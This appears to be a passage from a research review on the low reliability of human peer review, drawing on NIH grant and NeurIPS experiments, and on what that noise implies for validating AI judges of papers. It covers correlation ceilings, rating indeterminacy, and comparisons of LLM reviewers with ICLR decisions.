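Researchers usually have to stage grant review to test it, because the NIH does not let outsiders into its meetings. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the agency's procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The estimated reliability of the scores was zero, and the reviewers' written critiques showed no agreement about the applications' quality either.

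The reviewers' scores differed partly because they used the scale differently. NIH reviewers score applications from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). Although all the reviewers had the same instructions, they did not agree on what score a given number of strengths and weaknesses deserved. One reviewer might list three weaknesses and give a 2, while another lists three and gives a 5. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, a news report on the study, quotes one of the researchers as saying that each reviewer was internally consistent. Two reviewers can therefore hold similar opinions of an application and still give it very different scores.

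Erosheva, Martinková and Lee argue in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity* that the estimate of zero inter-rater reliability may be explained by the narrow range of quality among the 25 applications, all of which had eventually won funding, some after revision.

*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) gives a more precise answer, based on a larger experiment. It uses reviews that the team had originally collected to look for racial and gender bias. The team had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with the applicants' names replaced by invented ones. The NIH had funded half of the proposals at the first attempt. The other half won funding only after revision, but the scientists read the original, rejected versions. Each scientist reviewed three proposals, and each proposal had about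 26 reviewers, compared with the NIH's usual three.

Because each proposal had so many reviews, Forscher and colleagues could separate the variation in scores into stable differences between proposals, stable differences between reviewers, and everything else. Differences between proposals accounted for the least variation, and everything else accounted for by far the most. They estimated that the average score of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and that it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5, which they regard as a reasonable minimum for deciding what to fund.

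These two figures imply an R1 of about 0.08. Reaching the common threshold of 0.75 would then take around 36 reviewers, compared with 8 to 14 for the Norwegian funders. The choice of proposals probably explains part of the difference, because even the unsuccessful ones were good enough to win funding after revision. Still, when the NIH first reviewed the proposals, the funded half had an average score of 1.9 and the unfunded half 3.9, leaving out four that its panels never scored. A new group of three reviewers would have struggled to reproduce that gap.

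Agreement also depended on what the reviewers were scoring. Scores for the importance of the proposed research needed 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5, depending on whether differences in how harshly reviewers scored counted as error. Reviewers agreed most on the applicant's qualifications, with a reliability of about 0.3 for three reviewers. Forscher and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have judged applicants by counting their publications and earlier grants. Reviewers who did this would give similar scores whether or not the counts predict good research.

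### What discussion does to agreement

These scientists never discussed the proposals with each other, whereas real NIH panels meet to discuss their differences. For *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) organised and filmed four panels, with 42 experienced reviewers in total, to see what the meeting changes. The panels reviewed applications from the same pool of 25, but not every panel received every application.

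The panels followed the NIH's review procedure. Three reviewers read and scored each application before their panel met. The panel then discussed the half of its applications with the best preliminary scores, spending about 15 minutes on each. After each discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores, and the other panel members recorded theirs privately.

Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

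| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Three assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion raised agreement within panels from almost none to a respectable amount. Agreement between panels, for the applications that were discussed, was −0.01 before the meetings and stayed near zero afterwards. The higher figure in the first row covers all the applications, so it can't be compared directly with the other rows, which cover only those discussed. A second measure suggests that panels disagreed more after discussion. Among 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points, a change of borderline statistical significance.

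The rules of the meeting also inflate the 0.67. The three assigned reviewers first stated their scores aloud, and panel members who had not reviewed the application were expected to score within the range of those scores or announce that they were departing from it. Most of the panel therefore had a strong reason to score close to the assigned reviewers.

One application shows how this can happen. In each of two panels, three reviewers gave it an average score of 3.0 before the meeting. In the first panel, all three were ready to settle on 4 when the chair said this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems. One reviewer changed to 5, and the other two followed at once. The reviewers in the second panel also agreed closely, but their final average was still 3.0, two points below the first panel's.

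Pier and colleagues counted remarks like the chair's, in which one member challenged another's score. Panels with more of these challenges also changed more scores (a correlation of 0.98). But there were only four panels, so this is only weak evidence that the challenges caused the changes.

Scores can converge in a meeting because reviewers learn something new about the application or because they defer to one another. Pier and colleagues emphasise the second explanation, citing research on the pressure to conform in groups. Discussion did not bring the scores of separate panels closer together, as it should have if it mainly brought out facts about the applications, since separate panels would tend to discover the same facts. Much of the new agreement within each panel therefore probably depended on who its members were.

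Agreement within a panel doesn't prove that its members had good reasons for changing their minds. Suppose one panel finds a fatal flaw and agrees on a score, while another overlooks the flaw and agrees on a different score. Only the first panel is right, but both show the same level of agreement. Similarly, for 24 papers at NeurIPS in 2021, two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

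Discussion among reviewers also makes averaging their scores less effective. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, so averaging partly cancels them. If discussion leads three reviewers to the same mistake, their average keeps it and is little more accurate than one reviewer's score. Reference ratings collected after a discussion will therefore look more reliable than they are, and an AI judge that disagrees with them may only be disagreeing with the panel's most persuasive member.

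Other evidence also suggests that discussion does little for reliability, though not that it does harm. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment in which Fogelholm and others randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels and gave both the same 65 medical applications. Discussion did not make the panels' scores more reliable. At NeurIPS in 2021, author replies and reviewer discussions raised the correlation between committees only from 0.575 to 0.586. Discussion may also have little influence on the outcome. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

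### How far the experiments reach

Archives contain only one committee's view of each work. If its reviewers influenced one another, only a second committee can show whether their shared opinion reflects the work itself. Repeating the whole process also tests the final decision, including what area chairs and panels add to the scores. NeurIPS also assigned reviewers to the two committees at random, so differences between the committees cannot come from one having harder papers.

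The evidence comes from a narrow part of science, however. Both conference experiments took place at NeurIPS, and all of the grant experiments concerned biomedical or health research. The American grant experiments used only proposals that the NIH eventually funded, so they probably underestimate how well reviewers can separate good proposals from hopeless ones.

The NIH reviewers also knew that their scores would not decide anyone's funding, and may have taken less care than usual. In Pier and colleagues' panels, about four in five of those who answered a survey rated the exercise as very similar or identical to a real review. Forscher and colleagues told their reviewers to expect a conference call about the proposals, so that they would prepare as they would for the NIH. The call never took place. The NeurIPS experiments avoid this problem because the committees were making real decisions.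 In 2021, the committees also did not know that anyone was comparing them.

No reviewer in these experiments was asked to score the same work again later. The experiments show that a different committee would often decide differently, but not how often the same committee would reverse its decision.

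## The limit that human disagreement sets on validating a judge

At NeurIPS in 2021, two committees reviewed the same papers, and their average scores correlated at just under 0.6. An AI judge that copied the first committee's averages exactly would have had the same correlation with the second committee's. Part of any gap between a judge's scores and its reference ratings therefore comes from noise in the ratings. The ceiling is the average correlation that a perfect judge would reach with noisy reference ratings, and it depends on how well the reviewers agree.

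### Deriving the ceiling

The derivation uses the same model as the intraclass correlation, in which a reviewer's score is the work's true score plus an error. It assumes that the errors are independent of one another and of the true score. A perfect judge gives every work its true score.

Let V be the variance of the true scores and E the variance of one reviewer's errors. Averaging k reviewers leaves the true score as it was and divides the error variance by k, so the average has a variance of V + E/k. The perfect judge's scores have a variance of V. The covariance between the two is also V, because they have only the true score in common. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

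ceiling = V / √(V × (V + E/k)) = √(V / (V + E/k)) = √Rk

The last step holds because V / (V + E/k) is the definition of panel reliability. At ICLR 2026, R1 was 0.18. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of four reviewers then has a reliability of 0.72 / 1.54, or 0.47, and the square root of that is 0.68. A perfect judge of those papers would therefore correlate with the average of four reviewers at only 0.68. The table compares this with the highest and lowest reliabilities from the archives and experiments:

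| Reliability of one reviewer (R1) | Ceiling, 1 reviewer | Ceiling, 4 reviewers | Ceiling, 12 reviewers | Reviewers needed for a ceiling of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 (journal studies, pooled) | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 9 |
| 0.18 (ICLR 2026) | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 20 |
| 0.08 (NIH proposals that all eventually won funding) | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 50 |

The ceiling also falls when the works are similar in quality. For a shortlist of ICLR papers with a quarter of the variance in true quality found among all submissions, the ceiling against four reviewers would drop from 0.68 to 0.42. A judge could therefore look much worse on papers near the acceptance line than on all submissions, even if it were just as accurate.

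Researchers in other fields who test software against human ratings face the same limit. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) used ratings of how safe streets look, with a single-rating reliability of 0.14. That capped the correlation with human ratings at 0.37 for one rating per image, 0.78 for ten and 0.87 for twenty. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, derived the limit for ratings of sound and video by imagining an oracle that knows the true quality of every file. They also showed that even the oracle has an average squared error of E/k against the mean of k ratings, where E is the variance of the error in a single rating. If reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a perfect judge will typically miss the average of three reviewers by about 0.9 points.

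These formulas assume that every work has the same number of ratings, but conference papers vary in how many reviews they get. The method in *RHO-PERFECT* (Cumlin, 2026) allows for this, and for raters disagreeing more about some works than others. It estimates the noise in each work's average rating by dividing the variance among that work's ratings by the number of ratings. Subtracting the mean of these noise estimates from the variance of the works' averages gives an estimate of V. The ceiling is the square root of the ratio of this estimate to the variance of the averages. Cumlin recommends using at least 50 works with at least three ratings each.

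Researchers can check the ceiling by collecting a second set of ratings. The averages of two independent panels of the same size share only the true score, so they should correlate at Rk, which is the square of the ceiling. Cumlin tested this on four collections, two of speech clips, one of films and one of songs, by splitting each collection's raters into random halves. In three collections, the squared ceiling calculated from one half was within 0.01 of the correlation between the halves. In the fourth, the squared ceiling was 0.26 and the correlation was 0.30.

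In the NeurIPS experiment, the committees' scores had a correlation of about 0.58. By the same calculation in reverse, a perfect judge would have correlated with one committee's averages at about 0.76.

### Why matching human agreement is a low bar

Developers often defend an AI judge by showing that it agrees with humans as well as humans agree with each other. For ICLR's scores, that would mean a correlation of 0.18 with a single reviewer. A perfect judge would reach 0.42, because only the reviewer's score would contain errors. When two reviewers are compared, errors in both scores lower the correlation.

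Most judges make errors of their own. If RJ is the share of the variation in a judge's scores that comes from the true scores, and its errors are independent of the reviewers' errors, then:

correlation with the average of k reviewers = √(RJ × Rk)

A judge that correlates with one reviewer at 0.18 has an RJ of 0.18, the same as a reviewer. Equal agreement therefore shows only that the judge is about as good as one reviewer, and more than four-fifths of the variation in that reviewer's scores is noise. The next table shows how many reviewers' scores would have to be averaged to match judges with higher correlations:

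| Judge's correlation with one reviewer | Number of averaged reviewers with the same accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 |
| 0.30 | 4.6 |
| 0.35 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 36 |
| 0.42 | no limit |

A small difference in correlation can therefore mean a large difference between judges, and a small study cannot detect it. If a judge correlates at 0.30 with one reviewer per paper, the 95% confidence interval with 50 papers runs from 0.02 to 0.53, which includes both a nearly useless judge and a perfect one. With 1,000 papers, the interval runs from 0.24 to 0.36, which makes the judge equivalent to between two and eleven reviewers.

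*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) gives one ceiling for an ideal grader and a lower, "human-like" ceiling for a grader whose errors are as large as one human's. Software that reaches the lower ceiling may be good enough to replace a single human marker, but it can still improve.

Human disagreement limits validation much less when the reference combines many raters' scores. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) uses an archive of English-speaking tests in which about 80 trained raters scored each of 140 short speeches, nearly all by learners of English. For fluency, two raters' scores correlated at only 0.39 on average. One rater's scores correlated with the consensus at 0.62, close to the square root of 0.39, as the derivation predicts. With so many raters, the ceiling on a judge's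 correlation with the consensus was 0.99.

Uehara's scoring program, which combines speech timing with a language model's judgement, had an agreement of 0.82 with the raters' consensus on the 130 learners' speeches with usable audio, better than 81% of the individual raters. Compared with one rater at a time, it would have scored only about 0.5. That is higher than the 0.39 between raters, but anyone who expected a good program to score close to 1 would probably have thought it mediocre.

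### Comparisons with an averaged score

A judge looks even better when researchers measure its agreement with the average of several reviewers and compare that with the agreement between two individual reviewers. With an R1 of 0.18, a judge no better than one reviewer would correlate at 0.29 with the average of four reviewers and at 0.36 with the average of twelve. Both figures are higher than the 0.18 between two reviewers only because an average is easier to match than one reviewer's score.

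In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an AI judge correlated at 0.715 with the mean of 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated at only 0.158 on average. A judge no better than one of these experts would have correlated with the mean at about 0.34, and a perfect judge at about 0.87. The AI judge therefore agreed with the mean about twice as well as a typical expert would have, although comparing 0.715 directly with 0.158 suggests more than four times. The 0.34 and 0.87 are rough estimates, because the study used rank correlations and many of the scores were near the top of the scale.

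A similar limit applies to choices between two works. In *The Alien Space of Science*, two people who compared the same pair of research reports agreed 58% of the time. That is the rate expected if every pair split people 70 to 30, since two people would then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A perfect judge, which always picked the more popular report, would then agree with a given person 70% of the time. If the split varied between pairs, this maximum would be lower. The AI judge's 68% agreement is therefore nearly as high as possible, but the study was small and the result could easily be luck.

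### Correcting for noisy ratings

Dividing a judge's correlation with human ratings by the ceiling estimates how well its scores would correlate with the true scores. This can show whether a poor result comes from the judge or from noise in the ratings. In the study of street images, the software correlated with the average human rating at 0.26 and the ceiling was 0.74, so the corrected correlation was only 0.36. Noisy ratings explained some of the poor result, but most of it came from the software.

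Cumlin applied the ceiling to a program that predicts how people rate the sound quality of speech. The program's correlation with human ratings was 0.87 over a whole collection of clips, but only 0.39 on clips with bursts of distortion. The ceiling was also lower for the distorted clips, at 0.70 compared with 0.95 for the whole collection. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling gives 0.92 for the whole collection and 0.56 for the distorted clips. Noisier human ratings therefore explain only part of the drop, and the program was also worse at predicting ratings of distorted clips.

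For research papers, the correction is often imprecise because R1 is uncertain. If a study has two reviewers for each of 200 papers and estimates R1 at 0.18, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.31, so the ceiling against one reviewer could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.56. For a judge that correlates at 0.25 with one reviewer, the corrected correlation could then be anywhere from 0.45 to more than 1, the maximum for a correlation. When the estimate of R1 is zero, as it was for the NIH's mock review of funded applications, the correction can't be calculated because it requires dividing by zero.

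The correction also assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If reviewers come to share a mistake through discussion, the formulas count it as part of the true score and set the ceiling too high. Errors that the judge shares with the particular people who wrote the reference reviews inflate its correlation with those reviews. Some ICLR reviewers appear to have used AI to write their reviews. If they used the same model as the judge, the reviews and the judge's scores would share that model's errors, and the judge's correlation could exceed the ceiling.

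The ceiling limits the correlation that a validation study can find, but not how good the judge can be. A judge that perfectly reproduced the average opinion of comparable reviewers would still correlate with one reviewer at only 0.42. With enough papers and a good estimate of R1, researchers could establish that the judge reproduces this average despite the noise, but they would not have shown that its scores are correct. A judge that read the code and found an error most reviewers had missed would be more accurate than they were, but it would correlate less with their scores.

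### When the judge and the reviewers share a bias

Pieper and Voran call it a "very defensible axiom" that the average of enough votes converges on a file's true quality. This assumption is reasonable for sound and video, where quality largely means how a recording seems to the people who hear or watch it. But a research result can be unsound even if every reviewer likes the paper.

Suppose that reviewers respond equally to soundness and to polished prose, and that the two are unrelated. Out of every 100 units of variance in one reviewer's scores, 9 come from soundness, 9 from polish and 82 from the reviewer's own error, so R1 is 0.18. Now take a judge that measures polish perfectly and ignores soundness. Its correlation with one reviewer is

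9 / √(9 × 100) = 0.30

This is well above the 0.18 between two reviewers, so the judge passes the usual test even though it cannot tell sound research from unsound. Adding more reviewers does not reveal the problem. The judge's correlation with the average of twelve reviewers is 0.60, or 0.71 after correcting for noise. A judge that measured only soundness would get the same three figures, so no amount of agreement data could show which judge was better.

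Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found a real case in which the choice of panel decided the result. SummEval, a dataset for testing automatic summaries, contains 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers, who had the same instructions, rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had one AI judge score all the summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average:

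| | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's correlation with the panel's average | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Reliability of the panel's average | 0.71 to 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| Ceiling | 0.85 to 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Share of variation explained by which system wrote the summary | 18% to 34% | about 1% |

Each range covers the four qualities. Both panels were reliable, so correcting for noise changes the correlations little. For coherence, the judge's correlation rises from 0.57 to 0.64 with the experts and stays at 0.03 with the crowdworkers. The judge would look fairly good to someone who had only the experts' ratings and almost useless to someone who had only the crowdworkers'. Neither could have told from the reliability figures that the result depended on the choice of panel.

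The judge's low correlation with the crowdworkers does not seem to be due to a flaw in the judge. The experts' average ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07. Narayanan also tested six versions of the judge, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the average correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

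Each crowdworker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But their ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had summarised it, so they were of no use for ranking the systems. Narayanan suggests checking for this before trusting a set of ratings. A research-automation evaluation could likewise check whether the reference ratings differ between the agents that wrote the papers or only between the papers' topics. If they differ only between topics, the ratings may be no use for ranking the agents, or the agents may really be equally good.

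Narayanan's result does not show that the experts were right, or why the panels differed. The experts rated the summaries twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round, which probably made their ratings look more reliable than independent ratings would have. The crowdworkers rated the summaries once, without seeing anyone else's scores. The study covers one dataset, partly because few others publish separate ratings of the same works by two groups. Of the 13 resources Narayanan examined, only SummEval allowed the full comparison. Conference archives have a similar gap, because they contain reviewers' scores but not scores from a second group, such as engineers who tried to reproduce the same papers.

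### Works with more than one defensible grade

The ceiling rests on the assumption that each paper has a single true score and that every disagreement between reviewers is error around it. If half of all experts would give a paper 3 and the other half 8, its true score is the average, 5.5, and a statistically perfect judge would have to give it that score even though no expert would.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this problem rating indeterminacy, meaning that a rater may reasonably consider more than one answer correct. An earlier paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024), distinguishes two causes. An instruction is ambiguous if people can reasonably interpret it in different ways. For example, an American asked whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory may take the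 word as a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may know it as a wartime slur. An instruction is vague if it doesn't specify where to draw the line. The question of whether a paper makes a significant contribution is both ambiguous and vague, because it doesn't specify whom the contribution should matter to or how much.

Validation usually combines one answer from each rater into a single reference label, which can make graders with the same assessment appear to disagree. Suppose the reviewers and the judge would all rate both acceptance and rejection as defensible for certain borderline papers. If the reviewers reject these papers and the judge accepts them, the judge is marked wrong on every one. A judge whose assessments are quite different from the reviewers' could score better just by settling borderline cases the way they do.

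Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, called a response set, and then comparing how often people accept each answer with how often the judge does. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the standard procedure of choosing a judge by its agreement with single answers sometimes selected one that performed 31% worse than the judge their method chose. Researchers who use the standard procedure can therefore choose the wrong judge as well as misjudge how good it is.

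The first version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), shows how this can happen. It used online comments that people had rated for toxicity, with "not toxic" and "hard to say" merged into one answer. Nobody knows how often the people who chose that answer would also have accepted "toxic", so Guerdan and colleagues tried several assumptions. The test was how often a judge made the same decision as people about which comments to filter out:

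| Share who would also have accepted "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 6% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked higher on agreement with the majority's single answers under both assumptions, because those answers were the same in both. Mistral Small probably reached 100% by calling nearly every comment toxic, since its result changes from 6% to 100%. But the example shows that which judge is better can depend on information the single answers do not record. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets cannot be recovered from single answers, even if raters make no mistakes, unless the available answers cover every combination a rater might accept. Adding a "maybe" option to a yes-or-no question does this.

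In their simulations, increasing the number of ratings per item from one to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested. When raters could choose any combination of answers, one rating per item worked as well as three ratings that forced a single choice. For a rubric item such as whether a manuscript is of journal quality, allowing reviewers to answer "could go either way" might therefore be cheaper than hiring more reviewers.

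The method suits pass-or-fail items better than scores from 1 to 10, where a reviewer might have to consider every number separately. It also needs some way to tell a defensible opinion from a mistake. Guerdan and colleagues include rater error in their model, but no one can tell from the ratings alone which answers are errors. If two of a paper's four reviewers vote to accept it because they missed a false step in the main proof, acceptance is still not defensible. A validation study that counted both "accept" and "reject" as correct would give credit to a judge that missed the false step too.

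## AI judges compared with peer-review scores and decisions

An easy way to test an AI judge is to run it on papers that a conference has already reviewed. ICLR is the usual choice because it publishes reviews and decisions for both accepted and rejected papers. Some AI judges predict ICLR's decisions about as well as a second human committee would, although the judges' raw scores are often far too high.

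### The claim of parity with human reviewers

Yamada and colleagues report that their Automated Reviewer performs on par with humans. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to write five reviews of each paper and merge them into a verdict, and tested it on two sets of ICLR papers. The first set contained 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions the model might have seen in training. The second came from 2025, after the model's training data ends. The human benchmark came from papers that two committees each reviewed at NeurIPS in 2021. Yamada and colleagues treated one committee's decisions as correct and graded the other committee against them, leaving out withdrawn papers.

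| | NeurIPS committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Rejected papers wrongly accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers wrongly rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The drop in balanced accuracy after the cutoff is within the margin of error, so memorised decisions probably account for little of the result.

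The evidence supports the claim of parity fairly well on balanced accuracy. The 2025 figure equals the human one, and with samples of this size the true difference is unlikely to exceed about five or six points in either direction. The benchmark is also more demanding than a single reviewer's judgment, because it is a whole committee's decision.

But the Automated Reviewer and a human committee make very different mistakes. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and accepts 320. At its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 620 papers, including 354 (57%) that the conference had rejected. A second human committee would accept about 270, including 116 (43%) that the first had rejected.

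The Automated Reviewer's higher F1 score is not good evidence that it beats humans, because F1 depends on the share of papers accepted in the reference decisions. ICLR had accepted about 44% of the papers in the 2025 set, while the NeurIPS reference committee had accepted only 27%. The human score of 0.49 comes from the NeurIPS papers, where random decisions would score only about 0.35, so it is better than chance even though random decisions scored 0.47 and 0.48 on the two ICLR sets. Accepting every paper in the 2025 set would score 0.61, not far below the Automated Reviewer's 0.67. If the Automated Reviewer made errors at the same rates on the NeurIPS papers, its F1 would be 0.51 to 0.54, and most of its lead over the humans would disappear. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two pools of papers could explain the lead.

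One can separate the judge's leniency from its ability to tell good papers from bad. If its verdicts come from applying a cutoff to underlying scores that follow bell curves, its error rates imply an AUC of about 0.78 for the earlier papers and 0.74 for those from 2025. The same calculation gives 0.74 for the NeurIPS committee. Yamada and colleagues report lower AUCs of 0.69 and 0.65, apparently because they calculated them from yes-or-no verdicts. An AUC calculated that way equals balanced accuracy and isn't comparable with one based on finer scores.

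The judge seems to distinguish accepted from rejected papers about as well as a second committee does, but its acceptance threshold is very different. A perfect judge would do better than a second committee. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the 2021 results imply that two committees' underlying judgements correlate at about 0.5, so a perfect judge would correlate with one committee at the square root of that, or 0.71. Its balanced accuracy would be about 0.75 and its AUC about 0.84. Using the correlation of 0.58 between the committees' average scores instead raises these ceilings to about 0.78 and 0.87. All of these ceilings are approximate, because they come from NeurIPS and the judge's results come from ICLR, where decisions may be more or less noisy.

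### Predicting decisions from finer scores

Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested AIPR, a judge that scores papers on five dimensions, including novelty, rigour and clarity, and uses a formula to combine them into an overall score from 0 to 100. Georgantas ran it on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026: 150 rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 50 chosen for talks. The AUC was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.87) with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, and 0.87 (0.79 to 0.93) with the stronger GPT-5.4 on 100 of the same papers.

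Georgantas founded and runs the company behind AIPR and stands to gain from a good result. To limit cherry-picking, Georgantas published the hypotheses and main measures before comparing any score with an outcome. Georgantas later released the scores and analysis code, so anyone can check the statistics, but nobody outside the company can repeat the grading because the prompts are secret. The model could not have memorised the decisions, because ICLR announced them months after its knowledge cutoff. Seventy of the papers were online before the cutoff, but leaving them out hardly changed the AUC.

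Papers chosen for talks make up a third of the accepted papers in this sample, far more than at the real conference, and they should be easier than posters to tell from rejected papers. The larger share of talks seems to have made little difference, since the number of papers of each kind in each score band implies an AUC of about 0.80 for posters against rejected papers.

AIPR was most useful for finding weak papers. ICLR had rejected 90% of the papers that GPT-5.4-mini scored in the lowest fifth and 18% of those in the highest fifth. Rejected papers made up half of the sample, compared with 73% at the conference. After adjusting for this difference, Georgantas estimates that about 96% of the papers in the lowest fifth would be rejected.

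An AUC of 0.82 is close to the ceiling estimated from NeurIPS, and 0.87 is at the top of that estimate. AIPR may be nearly as good as a perfect judge, or it may share some of the reviewers' errors, such as overrating polished writing. Its scores for rigour and clarity correlate at 0.73, and Georgantas suspects that writing quality influences both. AIPR gave 77, one of its higher scores, to a well-written paper that ICLR rejected and that one reviewer called "an arguably trivial combination" of existing methods. AIPR also can't run a paper's code, so it will miss the same hidden faults as reviewers who read only the manuscript.

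Baumann and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about AI scores from the same conference. They took 8,015 papers with at least one review by a person and at least one that a detector had labelled as fully AI-generated, then used the average human score and the average AI score separately to predict each paper's decision. The AUC was 0.82 for the human scores and 0.71 for the AI scores.

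The comparison favours the human scores. Area chairs read the reviews before they decide, so the scores influence the decision they are used to predict. AI-generated reviews do too, but ICLR papers have about four reviews each and people wrote most of them, so the human scores usually have more influence. An average of three scores is also less noisy than a single score, and area chairs may give less weight to a review that looks machine-written. When Baumann and colleagues kept only the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUCs were 0.80 for human scores and 0.75 for AI scores, and the gap shrank by more than half.

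These AI-generated reviews are also weak evidence of how well a purpose-built judge would perform. Reviewers submitted them using unknown models and prompts, and some may have chosen the score themselves and asked a model to write only the text. AIPR's scores had no influence on ICLR's decisions but predicted those decisions about as well as the averaged human scores did. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples, but it suggests that the AUC of 0.71 reflects how reviewers use AI more than how well AI can judge papers.

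### Why correlations range from 0.15 to 0.60

Baumann and colleagues also had two models grade 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. The correlation between the models' scores and those of individual human reviewers was only 0.15. AIPR's scores correlated with reviewers' ratings at 0.52 with the smaller model and 0.60 with the larger. These results can both be right because the studies measured different things.

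Part of the gap comes from combining the two models. GPT-5.1's scores correlated with human scores at 0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.12, an average of 0.19. The combined figure is lower, probably because GPT-5.1 scored papers 1.2 points higher on average than Claude, and this difference in leniency adds noise when the two sets of scores are mixed.

The largest difference is in the reference ratings. Baumann and colleagues compared the models with one reviewer at a time, while Georgantas compared AIPR with the average rating of each paper's reviewers. At ICLR, where the reliability of a single reviewer (R1) is 0.18, a judge's correlation with the average of four reviewers should be about 1.6 times its correlation with one. The next table uses this to put both studies on the same footing. Figures marked with an asterisk are measured and the others are converted or calculated:

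| Judge | Correlation with one reviewer | Correlation with the average of four |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12* | 0.19 |
| One human reviewer | 0.18* | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.26* | 0.42 |
| AIPR with GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.52* |
| AIPR with GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.60* |
| A perfect judge | 0.42 | 0.68 |

By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was worse than a typical human reviewer, while GPT-5.1 was about as good as the average of two or three. Sampling error could account for much of the difference between them. Even if all 238 comparisons between GPT-5.1 and a human reviewer were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its correlation of 0.26 would run from 0.14 to 0.37, and the true interval is wider because each paper appears in several comparisons. Baumann and colleagues advise caution about these figures. Two human reviewers' scores for the same 60 papers correlated at only 0.14,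 so the combined correlation of 0.15 is no worse than the agreement between humans.

The studies also used different samples. Baumann and colleagues drew papers at random, while Georgantas took equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, including many more papers selected for talks than usual. The wider spread of quality in Georgantas's sample raises AIPR's correlations, though probably not by much. The gap between AIPR's average scores for accepted and rejected papers implies a correlation between score and acceptance of 0.54 when half the papers are accepted, and 0.50 at ICLR's acceptance rate of 27%.

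Differences between models and prompts may explain some of the remaining difference in results. The prompt may matter less than the model, since GPT-5.4 reached an AUC of 0.80 with a one-paragraph prompt. The timing of the scores could also matter. Baumann and colleagues used scores from before the authors replied, whereas Georgantas appears to have used final ratings, which are easier to predict because of the discussion that precedes them.

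For the same reasons, the ceiling of 0.68 is probably too low for AIPR's sample. A better guess may be 0.76, the figure implied by the two NeurIPS committees' average scores. Dividing AIPR's 0.60 by these two ceilings gives a corrected correlation of 0.79 to 0.88. For GPT-5.1, dividing 0.26 by the single-reviewer ceiling of 0.42 gives 0.61. Neither figure is precise. Georgantas could not calculate a ceiling for the sample because the data include only each paper's mean rating. AIPR's correlations compare ranks, while the ceiling formula applies to scores. AI-written reviews may also have inflated the agreement.

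Most of AIPR's agreement with reviewers comes from telling accepted papers from rejected ones. Its correlation with the mean rating was 0.29 among rejected papers, 0.03 among posters and 0.10 among talks. These correlations are low partly because papers in the same category have similar ratings. But they provide no evidence that AIPR can rank papers that are already good enough to accept, which it would need to do to compare two AI agents that both write competent papers.

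### Ratings of research ideas

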